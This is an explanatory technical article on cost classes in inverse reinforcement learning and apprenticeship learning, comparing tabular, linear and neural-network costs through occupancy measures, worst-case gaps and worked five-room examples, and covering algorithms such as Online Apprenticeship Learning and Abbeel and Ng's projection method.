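# Cost function classes in inverse reinforcement learning: tabular, linear and neural-network costs

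## What is a cost class, and why does apprenticeship learning need one?

Apprenticeship learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns a task from an expert's demonstrations, without access to the score that measures success. It is a branch of imitation learning and is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a score that would explain observed behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the problem its standard form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using highway driving as their example. A driver balances speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Many people can do this, and showing someone how is much easier than writing down the weight of each factor. Hardly anyone could write down those weights, and Abbeel and Ng admit that they could not.

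Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known cost function and searches for behaviour that keeps the cost low. In apprenticeship learning the cost function is unknown, so the designer usually assumes that it belongs to a cost class, which is a set C of candidate cost functions chosen before learning starts. If the designer chooses well, C contains the true cost function. Three classes are standard: tables of bounded costs, weighted sums of known features, and functions that a neural network computes from those features.

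### States, actions and occupancy

The setting is a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of sequential decisions. An agent moves among S states in episodes of H steps, choosing one of A actions at each step. If it takes action a in state s at step h, it moves to state s′ with probability p_h(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because these transition probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a | s) that the agent takes action a in state s at step h. A trajectory is the record of states and actions from one episode. The demonstrations are N trajectories that the expert produced by following its policy, π^E.

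A cost function c assigns a number c_h(s, a) to each step, state and action, and a good policy keeps the expected total cost low. Much of the literature instead uses rewards, whose expected total a good policy keeps high. A reward is a negated cost, r = −c, up to a constant. The constant doesn't change how policies compare, because adding b to the cost at each of the H steps adds H·b to every policy's total.

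What a policy does in an environment fits into one table, its occupancy measure d^π. The entry d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected cost at step h is then each possible cost times its probability, and the expected total is the sum over steps:

⟨c, d^π⟩ = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} c_h(s, a) · d_h^π(s, a)

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies two tables entry by entry and adds up the results. This form separates c, which is unknown, from d^π, which the agent controls.

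An occupancy measure fully describes the policy's behaviour. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) restates the result that, for endless episodes with discounted costs, each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. Dividing the entry for (s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy chooses a in s. A table of frequencies is valid only if the frequency with which the agent arrives in each state agrees with where it was before and with the transition probabilities.

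A small example shows why the choice of class matters. An agent in a start cell picks one of five rooms, A to E, and the episode ends there. Leaving the start cell has zero cost, so a cost function is five numbers, one for each room. Each room has two features (measurable properties), each either on (1) or off (0). The expert enters room A or D with probability 1/2 each. One learner splits its visits between rooms B and C, and another splits them between rooms A and E.

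| Room | Features | Expert | B–C learner | A–E learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| D | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last three columns are occupancy measures. Whether either learner counts as a good apprentice depends on which costs are possible.

### From an unknown cost to a worst case

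Write c* for the true cost and d^E for the expert's occupancy measure. The apprentice should do no worse than the expert:

⟨c*, d^π⟩ ≤ ⟨c*, d^E⟩

It cannot check this, since it does not know c*. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe the way round the problem that apprenticeship learning algorithms share. They demand the same inequality for every c in C. If c* is one of those costs, a policy that meets all the demands also meets the one that counts. The whole family of inequalities holds exactly when the largest difference between the two sides is zero or less, so a single optimisation problem can stand in for all of them:

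choose π to minimise max_{c ∈ C} [ ⟨c, d^π⟩ − ⟨c, d^E⟩ ]

The inner maximum is the worst-case gap, the largest amount by which the learner's expected cost can exceed the expert's for any cost in the class.

This protects the learner whenever the true cost c* is in C. If a policy's worst-case gap over C is at most ε, its gap under c* is also at most ε, because c* is one of the costs included in the maximum. The learner doesn't need to identify the true cost. A true cost that belongs to the chosen class is called realisable. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe et al., 2020) points out that the guarantee disappears when the true cost lies outside the class.

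Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which one player picks a policy and the other picks the cost that makes that policy worst relative to the expert. They plan for the worst case because the true weights are unknown. The expert's own policy has a gap of zero under every cost, so if the learner can in principle act as the expert does, the best achievable worst-case gap is at most zero. When d^E is known exactly, planning for the worst cost therefore gives a policy that does no worse than the expert under any cost in the class.

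Caution can limit how much the learner improves on the expert, however. If C contains the negative of every cost in it (up to a constant), then any saving over the expert under c is an equal loss under −c. The best achievable gap is then zero, and a learner that reaches it matches the expert under every cost in C, even where the expert does poorly. Syed and Schapire avoid this by fixing the sign of each feature's weight in advance, which leaves room for the learner to beat a poor expert. The derivation uses the expert's performance as the standard to meet and doesn't assume that it is good.

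Without a cost class, the learner would have to allow every possible cost, and the worst-case gap would be infinite for every policy that fails to reproduce the expert's occupancy measure exactly. If d^π differs from d^E in even one entry, some cost gives a positive gap, and multiplying that cost by any positive number multiplies the gap by the same number, so the gap can be made arbitrarily large.

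Ho and Ermon reach the same conclusion by a different argument. With no restriction or penalty on costs, the learned policy matches the expert's occupancy measure at every state and action. They explain that this is useless in practice because the learner has only a finite sample of the expert's behaviour, and in a large environment most entries of the estimated measure are zero. Exact matching would forbid every state and action missing from that sample. A cost class therefore has to at least limit the size of costs, and most classes also limit which differences in behaviour can matter.

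### Recovering the cost, or copying the actions

Matching the expert's performance is a less demanding goal than identifying the cost the expert was minimising. In the five rooms, alternating between rooms A and D is optimal if only rooms B and C are costly, if only rooms B, C and E are costly, or if all five rooms cost the same. No number of demonstrations in this environment can show which of these costs is the true one. A learner that alternates between rooms A and D performs as well as the expert under all three, so it does not have to identify the true cost.

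Abbeel and Ng make the same point about their own algorithm, which guesses a reward each round and may never find the correct one. Its guarantee depends only on how closely the learner's behaviour matches the expert's on the features. Ho, Gupta and Ermon do not try to learn the cost. Their method uses the worst-case cost as a temporary training signal and recomputes it each time the policy changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the behaviour induced by the recovered reward is what matters for imitation in the same environment, while transfer to another environment is a reason to want the reward itself.

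Behaviour cloning is a more direct alternative that learns no cost, so it needs no cost class. It also needs no access to the environment. It fits a policy by supervised learning, with each demonstrated state as the input and the expert's action as the label. The usual method, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes for robots, minimises the negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions, −Σ log π(a | s), over the demonstrated pairs. Cloning works well in the five-room example because the expert makes a single choice and the learner only has to count how often the expert chose each room.

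The clone does worse on longer tasks. Suppose it picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step, so that over H steps the chance of at least one mistake is up to about εH. A mistake can take the agent into states that the demonstrations never covered, where it may incur the full cost at each of up to H remaining steps. The extra cost can therefore grow like εH². *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cliff, where one wrong action leaves the agent stuck at the bottom for the rest of the episode. Comparing actions in the expert's states counts only the wrong step, while the occupancy measure also includes the time spent at the bottom. The paper proves that when a learner matches the expert's expected rewards to within ε per step, its shortfall grows at most like εH, compared with εH² for offline methods that compare actions only along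 the expert's trajectories. However, the learner must run its own policy in the environment to find out where it leads.

Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, tested the contrast in a small environment. Each episode began in one of 50 states, chosen at random, and the expert always took the action that brought it to the same final state. With few demonstrations, many starting states never appeared in the data, and there the clone acted at random. An apprenticeship learner that started from the clone's policy could still learn to head for the final state, because every expert trajectory ended there. The apprenticeship learner lost much less than the clone when data were scarce, but the difference almost vanished once the demonstrations covered most of the starting states.

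The case against cloning has weakened somewhat since then. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the quadratic growth comes partly from the analysis and the choice of loss. For a deterministic expert, with the log-likelihood loss and one policy shared across all steps, the bound on the clone's shortfall grows only linearly with H. The main results assume that the clone's policy class includes the expert's policy, and this assumption seems to matter a good deal. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that the shortfall grows strongly with the horizon in partially observable tasks, where the clone could not represent the expert properly. It suggests that this limitation may be a more fundamental cause than a shortage of data.

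Errors are worse in continuous control, such as moving a robot arm, where they can compound exponentially and no change to the learning procedure alone prevents it, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a learner with access to the environment's dynamics avoids this compounding if the true reward is in its reward class and the demonstrations are enough to estimate expected rewards across the class.

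The choice between inverse reinforcement learning and behavioural cloning therefore depends largely on whether the expert's reward or its policy is easier to describe. Using a cost class assumes that the expert's aims are simpler than its actions. Leaving computation aside, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour favour the inverse approach when a few reward parameters account for the expert but its policy is hard to write down directly. They favour cloning when the policy has a simple form and no reward in the class would produce it.

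### Three classes in five rooms

Shani and colleagues define the three standard classes as follows.

- **Bounded tabular costs** give each step, state and action its own number c_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, with no relation required between one entry and another.
- **Linear costs** have the form c(s) = w · φ(s), where φ(s) is a known list of k features of the state, each between −1 and 1, and w is an unknown list of weights of limited size.
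- **Neural-network costs** have the form c(s) = f(φ(s)), where f is a bounded function that a neural network computes, sometimes with the added condition that f is Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm limits the weight vector w to Euclidean length at most 1, while Syed and Schapire require non-negative weights that add up to 1. Features can also describe state–action pairs, which makes no substantive difference.

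These are the worst-case gaps of the two learners in the five rooms, with network outputs between 0 and 1:

| Learner | Tabular | Linear | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| B–C learner | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A–E learner | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

For the B–C learner, the worst tabular cost is 1 in rooms B and C and 0 elsewhere. The learner then incurs a cost of 1 in every episode and the expert incurs 0, so the gap is 1. Under a linear cost, the expected cost depends only on the average features. The expert's average is ½(1, 1) + ½(0, 0) = (½, ½), and the learner's is ½(1, 0) + ½(0, 1) = (½, ½). Both therefore have the same expected cost for any weights, and the gap is 0. A neural network can compute "exactly one feature is on", which no weighted sum of the two features can do. This function is 1 in rooms B and C and 0 in rooms A and D, so the gap is 1 again.

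The A–E learner differs from the expert only in going to room E where the expert goes to room D. A tabular cost can assign 1 to room E and 0 to room D, which gives a gap of 1/2. Linear and neural-network costs must assign both rooms the same cost because the rooms have the same features, so a bigger network would not help. If the expert avoids room E for a reason that the features leave out, a learner with linear or network costs can have a worst-case gap of zero and still incur the cost of entering room E in half its episodes.

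### The price of a larger class

Enlarging C can only raise a policy's worst-case gap or leave it unchanged, because a maximum over a larger set is never smaller. After shifting and rescaling, every bounded linear or network cost can be written as a table, and a large enough network can compute a weighted sum. The tabular class therefore distinguishes the most policies and the linear class the fewest. If nothing else mattered, the tabular class would always be the safest choice, because it is the most likely to contain the true cost.

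But the learner does not have d^E. It has an estimate, d̂^E, from N demonstrations. Let Δ be the largest error that this estimate causes in the expert's expected cost, over the whole class:

Δ = max_{c ∈ C} | ⟨c, d̂^E⟩ − ⟨c, d^E⟩ |

Suppose the learner finds the policy π̂ with the smallest worst-case gap against the estimate. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound its true gap in three steps. Replacing the true expert by the estimate changes the gap under any cost by at most Δ. Against the estimate, π̂ does at least as well as π^E would, because π̂ is the minimiser. And the gap between π^E and its own sample is at most Δ. So if the true cost is in C, the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most 2Δ. (They state the result with an extra term for methods that also reward randomness in the policy.)

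The set C must be large enough to contain the true cost, but each cost added to it is one more quantity to estimate from the demonstrations, which can make the learner do worse. Suppose the expert instead enters room D or room E with probability 1/2 each, and the learner sees a single demonstration, which ends in room D. Under a tabular cost that is 1 in room D and 0 elsewhere, the estimate of the expert's cost is 1 when the true value is 1/2, so Δ is at least 1/2. A learner that matches the sample always enters room D, and its cost under that table is 1/2 higher than the expert's. Under linear or network costs, Δ is zero and one demonstration is enough, because the two rooms have the same features. The inability of these classes to tell the rooms apart, which earlier hid the A–E learner's error, here protects the apprentice from sampling error.

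Theorists measure the size of a class by its covering number, the smallest number of functions needed to have one within a given distance of every function in the class. Shani and colleagues cite an analysis in which the error from limited demonstrations grows with the logarithm of that number. Tabular classes can make poor use of demonstrations even in tiny environments. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) constructs a problem with two states and two actions in which matching the expert's sampled frequencies is provably suboptimal. A class can also be too narrow. Ho and Ermon explain that if a class contains no cost that explains the expert, the learner cannot imitate the expert, and they consider this common for linear classes unless the features are designed very carefully.

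## What do bounded tabular costs assume, and how is a policy learned against them?

The bounded tabular class contains every table that gives each combination of step, state and action its own cost between 0 and 1. A table has H·S·A entries, so the class is a unit cube in H·S·A dimensions. Shani and colleagues call it the most general bounded set of costs for an environment with finitely many states, and they use it for all their proofs.

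Bounded tabular costs assume a finite number of states and actions, because each state-action pair needs its own entry at every step. The cost must depend only on the current step, state and action, so a fine for passing the same toll gate twice is outside the class unless the state records whether the driver has already passed it. The cost must also have known limits, which are 0 and 1 by convention.

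The class of bounded tabular costs assumes no relation between entries, so the same room can have zero cost at step 3 and a high cost at step 4.

### Does it matter that the expert minimises a cost?

Apprenticeship learning usually assumes that the expert is minimising some cost. Shani and colleagues remark that this assumption already restricts the policies under consideration, even with no limit on the cost, because there are typically fewer policies that minimise a cost than deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in a given state and step).

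The remark is right for any one informative cost, but it needs a caveat when every cost in the box is available. For any policy, the box contains a table that assigns cost 0 to each action the policy sometimes takes and cost 1 to each action it never takes. The policy's total cost under this table is zero, which is the lowest possible. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal under some reward function, and that a deterministic policy can be made the only optimal one. The assumption therefore doesn't rule out any individual expert.

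Tabular costs can't express some sets of equally good policies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two states and two actions in each, which makes four deterministic policies. If every policy is acceptable except the one that takes action 2 in both states, any reward that makes the three acceptable policies optimal also makes the fourth optimal. Similarly, a tabular cost can't express a rule such as "take a shortcut at one junction or the other, but never at both" unless the state records which shortcuts the agent has taken.

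For learning a policy, none of this matters much, because the worst-case gap doesn't depend on whether the expert was minimising anything.

### The worst-case gap is a distance between occupancy measures

For this class the worst cost has a simple form. Write δ_h(s, a) = d_h^π(s, a) − d_h^E(s, a) for the learner's excess visits to an entry. Then:

max_{c} Σ_h Σ_{s,a} c_h(s, a) · δ_h(s, a) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} max(δ_h(s, a), 0)

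= Σ_h ½ Σ_{s,a} |δ_h(s, a)|

The first line holds because the worst cost table has a 1 wherever the learner visits more often than the expert and a 0 wherever it visits less often. The second holds because both occupancy measures sum to 1 at each step, so the learner's total excess equals its total shortfall.

The sum ½ Σ |δ_h| is the total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It lies between 0 and 1, so the worst-case gap lies between 0 and H. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) lets costs range from −1 to 1 and gets the same expression without the factor of ½.

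The tabular gaps in the five rooms, 1 for the B–C learner and 1/2 for the A–E learner, are both distances of this kind.

If the gap is zero, the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's in every entry. The learner must then take each action with the same probability as the expert in every state the expert reaches. Its actions in other states are unconstrained, because it never reaches them.

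Because costs are bounded, rare deviations from the expert add little to the gap. If a learner enters room E in 1% of episodes where the expert would enter room D, its gap is 0.01. However, the class contains the table 1 − c for every table c in it, so no learner can have a gap below zero, and none is guaranteed to improve on the expert.

If the transition probabilities are known, the learner can minimise this distance directly. Xu and colleagues show that the problem can be non-convex in the policy's action probabilities, because the occupancy measure at a late step contains products of those probabilities from all the earlier steps. The problem becomes a linear program when it is written in terms of the occupancy measure, so it can be solved in polynomial time. If the transitions are unknown, the learner has to estimate them while it improves its policy.

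### Online Apprenticeship Learning

Online Apprenticeship Learning (OAL), the algorithm of Shani and colleagues, treats the min–max problem as a game between two update rules. One changes the policy to lower its cost, and the other changes the cost to widen the gap between learner and expert. The older algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire solve a complete reinforcement learning problem in every round. OAL takes one small step on each side instead. Episode k goes as follows:

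1. **Roll out the policy.** The agent follows its current policy π^k for one episode and records where each action led.
2. **Estimate the policy's occupancy measure.** OAL uses counts from earlier episodes to estimate the transition probabilities. It then starts from the initial state and moves probability forward one step at a time, through the policy and the estimated transitions. The result is an estimate d̂^k.
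3. **Evaluate the actions.** Working backwards from the last step, OAL computes Q_h^k(s, a), the expected cost from step h onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π^k. It subtracts a bonus for rarely tried actions, to encourage exploration.
4. **Update the policy.** OAL multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

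   π_h^{k+1}(a | s) ∝ π_h^k(a | s) · exp(−t_π · Q_h^k(s, a))

5. **Update the cost.** OAL raises the cost of entries that the learner visits more often than the expert and lowers the cost of entries that it visits less often:

   c_h^{k+1}(s, a) = clip( c_h^k(s, a) + t_c · [ d̂_h^k(s, a) − d̂_h^E(s, a) ] )

   Here "clip" replaces anything below 0 by 0 and anything above 1 by 1.

The numbers t_π and t_c are step sizes. After both updates, OAL adds the new episode to its transition counts. (One equation in the paper's appendix has the opposite sign in the cost update. That version would make the learner's excess visits cheaper, so the formula above follows the algorithm as listed.)

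If an action at step 1 leads to a state that the expert avoids at step 10, the action's Q-value includes the high cost of that state, so the policy becomes less likely to choose the action.

### Why both sides take small steps

Both updates are forms of mirror descent, a general method for improving a choice in small steps. Each step optimizes a linear approximation of the objective, with a penalty for moving far from the current choice. The user picks a distance measure that suits the set of allowed choices.

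For action probabilities, OAL uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(a)/π^k(a)) under the new policy. In a given state, the update minimises

Σ_a π(a) · Q(a) + (1/t_π) · Σ_a π(a) · log(π(a)/π^k(a))

over probabilities that add up to 1. At the minimum, the derivative is the same for every action, which gives log π(a) = log π^k(a) − t_π·Q(a) + constant. Taking exponentials produces the multiplication rule in step 4. The rule can never bring back an action whose probability is exactly zero, so the initial policy has to give every action some probability.

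OAL uses squared Euclidean distance for costs, so the update is a gradient step followed by a projection to the nearest point in the allowed set. For a box, the objective and the squared distance are both sums with one term per entry, and the limits on each entry don't depend on the others. The problem therefore splits into H·S·A separate problems, each with one unknown between 0 and 1, and clipping solves each of them exactly. If the class instead limited the sum of all the costs, raising one entry could force others down. Shani and colleagues chose the box partly to avoid projecting onto a set like that, which they expect to be more complicated and less practical.

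Small steps matter because with large ones the policy and the worst cost table can cycle forever. Suppose the expert splits its visits equally between rooms A and D, while the learner always enters room A. The worst table then has a cost of 1 for room A and 0 for room D. A learner that jumps to the best policy for that table may always enter room D, after which the worst table has a cost of 1 for room D and 0 for room A. The latest policy never matches the expert, although the average over the rounds does.

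Shani and colleagues turn this idea about averages into a guarantee. They measure each side's regret, which is how much worse its sequence of choices did than the best single choice in hindsight. Call the regrets R_π for the policy and R_c for the cost. The argument has three parts:

- By the definition of R_π, the learner's total cost over K episodes, under the costs that OAL actually used, exceeds that of any fixed policy by at most R_π. The expert's policy is one such policy.
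- By the definition of R_c, no single table would have produced a total gap more than R_c larger than the one those costs produced.
- Estimating the expert's occupancy measure from demonstrations adds at most 2Δ per episode, where Δ is again the largest sampling error over the class.

Together these give

worst-case gap of the average policy ≤ (R_π + R_c)/K + 2Δ

With the exploration bonus, mirror descent keeps both regrets growing no faster than the square root of K. The first term therefore shrinks towards zero as the learner plays more episodes, while reducing the 2Δ term requires more demonstrations.

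The guarantee covers the average of the K policies, not the last one. To use the guarantee, an agent can pick one of the policies at random at the start of each episode and follow it to the end.

### A cost update in the five rooms

Suppose the learner initially enters each of the five rooms with probability 0.2, and every room starts with a cost of 0.5. The expert enters rooms A and D with probability 0.5 each. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the demonstrations show these frequencies exactly, leave out the exploration bonus, and use large steps, t_c = 1 and t_π = 2.

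The learner visits room A less often than the expert, so the cost update for room A is

0.5 + 1 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.2

Room D gets the same result. The expert never enters room B, so its new cost is

0.5 + 1 × (0.2 − 0) = 0.7

The costs of rooms C and E also change to 0.7. Rooms D and E have identical features, but their costs move in opposite directions because each room has its own entry in the table. The policy doesn't change in this episode, since the old costs were all equal.

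In the next episode, the update for room A gives 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and clipping raises it to 0. The policy now changes too. OAL multiplies the probabilities of A and D by exp(−2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.67 and the others by exp(−2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.25, then rescales. The first four episodes use these values:

| Episode | Probability of A and of D | Probability of B, of C and of E | Cost of A and of D | Cost of B, of C and of E | Worst-case gap |
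|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0 | 1 | 0.08 |

The real algorithm updates much more slowly. If each room's cost is assigned to the action of entering it, this example has one step per episode, one state and five actions. For a run of 10,000 episodes, the step sizes in the paper's proofs are then about 0.016 for the cost and 0.018 for the policy.

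The costs in the last row explain the expert's behavior perfectly, but so do many other tables. Room E has a cost of 1 only because the expert never went there.

Later work extends this two-sided scheme beyond tables. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) also use mirror descent to learn the reward and collect one new trajectory per episode, but their method works with any convex class of rewards that meets certain limits on its complexity. It adds a penalty on large rewards. In each episode, it plans a new policy from scratch against the current reward, with a penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, whereas OAL only adjusts the previous policy.

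### Where tables break down

Tabular costs are very general because each entry can be set independently, but this also prevents them from generalising between states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the same difficulty for tables of action values, where an update changes only one entry and two states are unrelated unless they have the same index. An agent must therefore visit almost everything it needs to know about.

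OAL's cost table has this problem in two forms. If neither the demonstrations nor the learner's estimated occupancy measure includes a state, the cost update adds zero and that state's entry keeps its arbitrary starting value. If the learner visits a state that the demonstrations happen to miss, the state's cost rises just as it would if the expert deliberately avoided it, even if the demonstrations contain many nearly identical states.

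The environment can sometimes connect states that a tabular cost treats separately. Xu and colleagues give an example with two good states, s¹ and s², and a bad state that the agent can't escape. Each episode lasts two steps and starts in either good state with probability 1/2. The expert's action always leads to a good state, while the other action leads to the bad one. The expert gives two demonstrations, and both happen to start in s¹.

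Behaviour cloning has no data for s² at the first step, so it picks an action there at random and loses 0.5 of the possible total reward of 2. If a learner minimising the total variation distance takes the expert's action there with probability β, its distance from the demonstrations, with costs between 0 and 1, is 1 − β/2, which is smallest when β = 1. The learner therefore finds the right action in a state it has never seen demonstrated, because the wrong action would lead to a state the expert never visits.

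In a larger version with 20 states and 1,000 steps, Xu and colleagues gave each learner one demonstration. The clone fell short of the expert by about 999 out of 1,000, while the matching learner fell short by 0.7.

This help disappears when actions don't affect where the agent goes. In another of their examples, each episode has one step and starts in either of two states with probability 1/2, but four of the ten demonstrations start in the first state and six in the second. The expert's action is the only good one in both. A learner can take the wrong action in a fifth of its visits to the first state and still match the demonstrations' frequencies as closely as possible. It starts in that state and takes the expert's action in 0.4 of episodes, as in the sample, and correcting the mistake would raise this to 0.5. So matching the sample's frequencies can permit a mistake even in a state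 that the demonstrations cover.

Table size is a more basic obstacle. If a state consists of ten measurements, each rounded to one of ten levels, there are ten billion states. With five actions and 100 steps, the cost table has five trillion entries. OAL also needs transition estimates for pairs of states, which take up to 5 × 10²² entries. Using a neural network for the policy doesn't solve this, because the matching problem still has a separate condition for every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon point out that this defeats the purpose of approximating the policy.

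Even unlimited storage wouldn't make tabular costs work with continuous states. If the learner's position varies continuously, so that it has zero probability of landing on any exact position in the demonstrations, its total variation distance from the sample is 1 at every step. This is true whether the learner passes a millimetre from the expert's path or a kilometre away. Every such learner has the maximum gap of H, so the gap can't show which changes would improve the policy.

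A designer can divide the space into cells and give each cell one entry. This makes the table finite, but every state in a cell has the same cost. The designer therefore has to decide which differences between states can affect the cost, which is the same decision as choosing features.

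## What do linear costs assume, and how is a policy learned against them?

A linear cost has the form c(s) = w · φ(s), where the designer chooses the k features in φ and only the weights w are unknown. For highway driving, the features might record whether the car is touching another car, whether it is off the road and how slowly it is going. The designer has to know that these things matter, but not how much delay is as bad as one collision.

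Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, defend the assumption by arguing that people often struggle to describe a reward exactly but can easily say what it depends on. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, point out that someone has to find the features beforehand, which is generally not trivial. Linearity restricts only how the features combine, so a designer who thinks that cost grows with the square of speed can list squared speed as a feature.

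### From occupancy measures to k numbers

Substituting c(s) = w · φ(s) into the formula for expected cost gives

⟨c, d^π⟩ = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} [w · φ(s)] · d_h^π(s, a) = w · Φ(π)

where Φ(π) = Σ_h Σ_{s,a} φ(s) · d_h^π(s, a)

The weights can be taken out of the sum because they are the same at every step and in every state. The remaining factor, Φ(π), is a list of k numbers called the policy's feature expectations. Each number is the expected total of one feature over an episode, such as the expected number of steps in contact with another car.

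If Φ^E denotes the expert's feature expectations, the learner's expected cost under weights w exceeds the expert's by w · (Φ(π) − Φ^E). When Φ(π) = Φ^E, the two costs are therefore equal for any weights. In one of Abbeel and Ng's test environments, which has 16,384 states and four actions, a tabular learner would have to match 65,536 frequencies at every step, while a linear learner using their 64 features has to match only 64 totals.

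The learner needs only feature vectors from the expert, not the states it visited or the actions it took. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) analyses this setting. One of its examples is learning to drive from a video that shows the car's movements but not the driver's actions.

### What the limit on the weights means

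The vector δ = Φ(π) − Φ^E is the learner's excess of each feature over the expert. The worst-case gap is the largest value of w · δ over the weights w that the designer allows. The table shows four common choices of allowed weights for two learners and two features. One learner has more of the first feature than the expert and less of the second, and the other has less of both.

| Allowed weights | Name | Worst-case gap | δ = (0.3, −0.4) | δ = (−0.3, −0.4) |
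|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares add up to at most 1 | ℓ2 ball | Euclidean length of δ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute values add up to at most 1 | ℓ1 ball | Largest absolute entry of δ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Each between −1 and 1 | ℓ∞ ball | Sum of absolute entries of δ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Non-negative, adding up to 1 | Simplex | Largest entry of δ | 0.3 | −0.3 |

Under the ℓ2 ball, the worst weights point in the direction of δ, so the gap is the straight-line distance between the two lists of totals. The ℓ1 ball limits the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the worst case puts all the weight on the feature with the largest mismatch. Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros (2022), in *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning*, use the ℓ∞ ball, which limits each weight separately, so every weight can be large at once and the mismatches add up. Abbeel and Ng assume that the true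 weights lie in the ℓ1 ball but run their algorithms with the ℓ2 ball, which contains the ℓ1 ball.

The simplex also rules out negative weights, so more of a feature never lowers the cost. The designer therefore has to define every feature as something bad, such as slowness instead of speed. This restriction allows the gap to be negative. The second learner has less of both features than the expert, so its cost is lower under any weights in the simplex.

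Tabular costs are the special case of linear costs with one indicator feature for each combination of step, state and action, equal to 1 for that entry and 0 otherwise. The feature expectations are then the occupancy measure itself. The limits on the weights still differ, because the tabular class lets each entry reach 1 independently, while the ℓ2 ball and the simplex limit the entries jointly. For example, if the expert spreads its visits evenly over 100 rooms and the learner does the same over 100 different rooms, the tabular gap is 1, the largest possible in a one-step task. With the same indicator features, the gap is about 0.14 under the ℓ2 ball and only 0.01 under the simplex.

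### The max-margin and projection algorithms

Abbeel and Ng's two algorithms alternate between guessing a cost and planning a policy for it. Both need a planner that can find the best policy for any given cost. In terms of costs, the max-margin algorithm works as follows:

1. Start a list with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of Euclidean length at most 1, under which the expert's expected cost is lower than that of every policy on the list by the largest possible margin t.
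3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, plan the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 is the problem a support vector machine solves when it separates two groups of points. Here one group contains only the expert's feature expectations, and the other contains those of the listed policies. When the algorithm stops, no allowed weights make the expert better than every listed policy by more than ε.

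The projection algorithm avoids the optimisation in step 2. It keeps one running point, Φ̄, which starts as the feature expectations of an arbitrary policy. Each round sets the weights to w = Φ̄ − Φ^E, plans the best policy π for that cost, and moves Φ̄ towards Φ(π):

α = (Φ(π) − Φ̄) · (Φ^E − Φ̄) / ‖Φ(π) − Φ̄‖²

Φ̄ ← Φ̄ + α · (Φ(π) − Φ̄)

The new Φ̄ is the point nearest to the expert on the line through the old Φ̄ and Φ(π).

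Take the five rooms again, but suppose the expert enters room A in 50% of episodes, room B in 30% and room D in 20%. Rooms A and B have the first feature and only room A of these three has the second, so Φ^E = (0.8, 0.5). The learner starts by always entering room D, which gives Φ̄ = (0, 0) and w = (−0.8, −0.5). Under these weights, room A costs −1.3, room B −0.8, room C −0.5, and rooms D and E 0. The planner picks room A, whose features are (1, 1). Then α = (0.8 + 0.5)/2 = 0.65, and Φ̄ moves to (0.65, 0.65). Three rounds look like this:

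| Round | Planned room | α | New Φ̄ | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D | – | (0, 0) | 0.94 |
| 1 | A | 0.65 | (0.65, 0.65) | 0.21 |
| 2 | B | 0.28 | (0.75, 0.47) | 0.06 |
| 3 | A | 0.08 | (0.77, 0.52) | 0.04 |

Each round brings Φ̄ closer to Φ^E. The planner could choose the expert's policy, so the policy it does choose has a cost under w no higher than the expert's. The chosen policy therefore lies at least as far as the expert in the direction from Φ̄ to Φ^E, and moving Φ̄ part of the way towards it shortens the distance to Φ^E.

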